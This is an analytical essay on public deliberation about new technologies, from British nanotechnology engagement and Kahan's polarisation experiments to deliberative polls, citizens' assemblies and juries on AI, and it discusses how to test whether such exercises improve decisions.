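British scientists tried to begin sooner with nanotechnology. A 2004 report from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended "upstream" engagement, which Pidgeon describes as discussion before there are significant applications or controversy. Most people had not yet heard of nanotechnology. In a survey of 1,005 people that January, only 19 per cent could define it at all. Of those who could, 68 per cent thought it would improve life over the next 20 years and 4 per cent thought it would make life worse.

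People who discussed nanotechnology in workshops were enthusiastic about some uses and worried about long-term uncertainties. They also asked which institutions they could trust to control the technology. Toxicology tests of new particles would not answer that question, so there was no reason to wait for the results before discussing it.

One of these exercises did affect a decision. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held public workshops on nanotechnology in healthcare and used the results to help shape a call for research proposals. The decision was small, but the council controlled the money and had not yet spent it.

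### Kahan's experiment

An American experiment suggested that informing the public early could divide it. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested whether people would come to favour nanotechnology as they learned about it or would split according to their values.

In December 2006, 1,862 Americans completed an online survey that took about ten minutes. Roughly 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm to people who breathed in the particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, and whether by a little or a lot.

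The researchers also measured values on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with clear ranks and authority) to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to dismiss the risks of a new technology, because acknowledging them can justify restrictions on business. They expected egalitarian communitarians, who tend to distrust business, to emphasise the risks.

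The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

| | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical people | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

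The information did not change the overall average, but it moved people with opposite values in opposite directions. A later chapter, *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, presents the result more dramatically. It estimates that without the information, about 61 per cent of each group in the last two rows would say that benefits outweighed risks. With the information, it estimates that 86 per cent of the hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of the egalitarian communitarians would say so.

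Those percentages come from a statistical model. The difference between the two groups' actual averages was only 0.24 on a four-point scale. Fewer than 90 people of each type, on average, read the balanced information, and the split between hierarchical people and egalitarians was statistically weak. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information can make people disagree more, but weaker evidence that the effect is large.

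Surveys had suggested a better outcome, because people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to like it. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern, with 81 per cent of the better informed expecting more benefit than risk, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the better informed were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that, so people who worry less about risks in general were probably more likely to take an interest in the technology.

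*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments on what widens or narrows the division. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values. When people saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the argument, their views tended to converge.

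In the other study, 1,600 people read one of four invented newspaper articles with the same balanced passage in the middle. Among white men who were hierarchical individualists, 49 per cent thought the risks were large after reading the article about consumer goods, compared with 62 per cent after reading the one about helping the government to monitor pollution. An article about companies profiting from environmental clean-up did not reassure everyone, although the researchers had expected it to.

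Postponing public discussion would not have stopped people from forming opinions. In the first experiment, about 80 per cent of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet about 90 per cent were willing to say whether its risks or benefits were greater. The researchers feared conflict over nanotechnology, but it never became as divisive as nuclear power. This might be because of early engagement or because most people never gave the subject much thought.

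### Does talking it through help?

The people in Kahan's experiment read two paragraphs alone, without discussing them or asking questions. In deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite participants to read balanced material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator and put questions to experts. The participants then answer the same survey again. Organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a part in constitutional changes in Mongolia, according to Democracy Technologies.

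These polls have brought opponents closer together on subjects at least as divisive as nanotechnology. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters to discuss five issues, including immigration and healthcare, over a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most and came to dislike each other less, while a control group that stayed at home did not change in this way. After a later cross-party poll on American elections, support for online voter registration had risen from 45 to 65 per cent and support for automatic registration from 48 to 56 per cent, according to a press release copied by Longterm Wiki.

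So balanced information doesn't have to polarize people, at least if they discuss it with people who disagree. But those polls covered familiar political questions and compared parties rather than Kahan's cultural groups. Nobody has shown that a deliberative poll would undo the split he found over an unfamiliar technology. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be unusually willing to listen.

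### Deliberative polls on AI

The best-known deliberative poll on AI took place in October 2023, when Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to ask what principles should guide AI chatbots. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Majorities in each country were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations, or behave like people, as long as users knew.

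The full report from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also compares participants with a control group that did not deliberate. This matters because opinion about chatbots was changing anyway. If support for a proposal rose by 8 percentage points among participants and by 3 in the control group, deliberation could account for only 5 points of the participants' increase.

Meta chose both the question and what to do with the answers. The main follow-up that Broxmeyer (2024) announces in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* is to publish the results and hold another forum in more countries. Those steps are useful, but they did not commit Meta to change its chatbots.

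In October 2024, participants in Meta's next forum discussed how far AI agents should act on their own initiative and adapt to users. According to press coverage listed in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, people were open to useful AI but worried that chatbots would replace human relationships.

### Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

A Swiss assembly in November 2025 is one of the most fully documented early public deliberations on AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, describes how participants were recruited in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). It wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers selected 40 of the 177 by a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population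 in age, sex, education and politics.

Before the assembly, 37 per cent of the survey respondents felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 per cent felt negative. 10 per cent had high trust in technology companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 57 per cent for universities.

The 40 members first heard a professor from the centre explain how AI works and what resources it needs. They discussed regulation and data security with one member of parliament from the Centre party and one from the Greens, and questioned experts again on the second day. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, retraining for people who lose their jobs, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a police and government task force on cybercrime. Most of these address problems that people already have or can easily foresee, so Nordmann's fear that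 speculation would crowd out present problems did not come true here.

By the end, members reported a more favourable view of AI on average, but wanted limits on its power to make decisions on its own. Without a control group, the effect of the arguments cannot be separated from the effect of spending four pleasant days with people who work on AI. The centre calls the proposals a working basis for future debate. No public body had promised to adopt them or reply to them.

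In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. It made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and called AI a "defining opportunity", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A patients' organisation ran the jury, so here too no government had agreed to act on the results.

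An Irish parliamentary committee has since asked for a national citizens' assembly on AI, as RTÉ reported in December 2025. Six months later, the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage led to referendums, so a national assembly might have more influence than the jury did.

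An event in Edinburgh in spring 2026 had 99 participants but lasted only a day. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes it as a stakeholder assembly, meaning that the participants already had an interest in the subject. Their recommendations on skills, health data and democratic oversight may be sensible, but they did not come from a representative sample of the public. Pidgeon had warned after GM Nation against confusing stakeholders with the public.

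### Knowledge, framing and influence

Critics of these exercises often say that ordinary people know too little, and some proposals do show a lack of knowledge. For example, the Swiss assembly wanted a label, secured by a tamper-proof digital signature, to prove that a person had created a work. A signature can prove who submitted a picture and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the person made it without AI. An engineer could have quickly pointed this out, which is a reason to have experts check proposals before the final vote.

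Other questions need less technical knowledge. The Cambridge panel had to decide how much extra risk a laboratory's neighbours should accept, and a molecular biologist has no special authority on that. Technical experts also have no special authority on whether workers who lose their jobs to AI deserve more help than people who lose them for other reasons. The case for deliberation is strongest when people disagree about values or about what the problem is, as in Nordström's argumentative approach.

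Organisers can influence the result by choosing the question, the experts and the examples. Kahan's newspaper experiment shows that even a change of example can matter. In the Swiss case, a university's AI centre organised the assembly, supplied its main expert and later reported that members had become more favourable to AI. One proposal is to give AI research lasting public funding, with that university named as a possible recipient. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but people cannot easily notice when an argument has been left out. Giving critics and supporters of AI equal control over the programme would reduce the problem, as would inviting experts with a wider range of values.

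Whether anyone acts on the results seems to depend mostly on who asked for them. In Cambridge, Denmark and the British research council, the people who received the results had a decision to make and the power to make it. In GM Nation the government had both, but had not said how the debate would affect its decision. Rowe and colleagues report that many participants suspected at the time that the debate would make little difference. A government could promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons, without promising to obey a panel that could be wrong and that nobody elected.

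Early opinions may also change. The 77 recruits in GM Nation changed theirs within two weeks, and AI is changing faster than GM crops did. There is some evidence that the effects of deliberation can last. A year after the 2019 poll, the Americans who took part still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted. But people aren't necessarily right to keep their opinions, and they should reconsider if they learn that AI has become more dangerous. A panel could meet again every year or two, with some of its original members, to decide which of its conclusions still hold. This would fit the way planners use provisional decisions and triggers under deep uncertainty.

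### Has anyone tested whether the decisions are better?

Most research on deliberation measures whether the participants were representative, whether the process was fair and how opinions changed. A process could do well on all three and still lead to a bad decision. Rowe and colleagues started with nine criteria for judging GM Nation. They dropped cost-effectiveness because it was unclear and hard to establish, although it came closest to measuring whether the debate was worth having. They also worked unpaid, because the debate's budget had no money for an evaluation.

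A proper test of early deliberation would need many similar decisions. Suppose several hundred city councils are considering AI software for their housing lists. Researchers could randomly assign some to hold a citizens' panel before signing a contract, some to hold one a year after installation, and the rest to decide as usual. After three years they could compare costs, errors, successful appeals and the number of councils that had abandoned the software. Including the late panels would show whether any benefit came from deliberating at all or from deliberating early.

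The researchers would have to choose the measures in advance. Rowe and colleagues compare judging an exercise afterwards to a football match whose goalposts stay invisible until the final whistle. If 30 per cent of councils normally abandoned the software and a panel cut this to 20 per cent, the researchers would need about 290 councils in each group, by a standard calculation. If a panel cut it to 10 per cent, they would need about 60. No such test is possible for a single national decision, such as whether to license advanced AI models.

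Nobody seems to have run a trial like this for AI or for the earlier technologies. The closest is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. In tests, the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The experiment compared actual results, as a good trial should, but the participants voted online without discussing the principles together, so it tested public input rather than deliberation.
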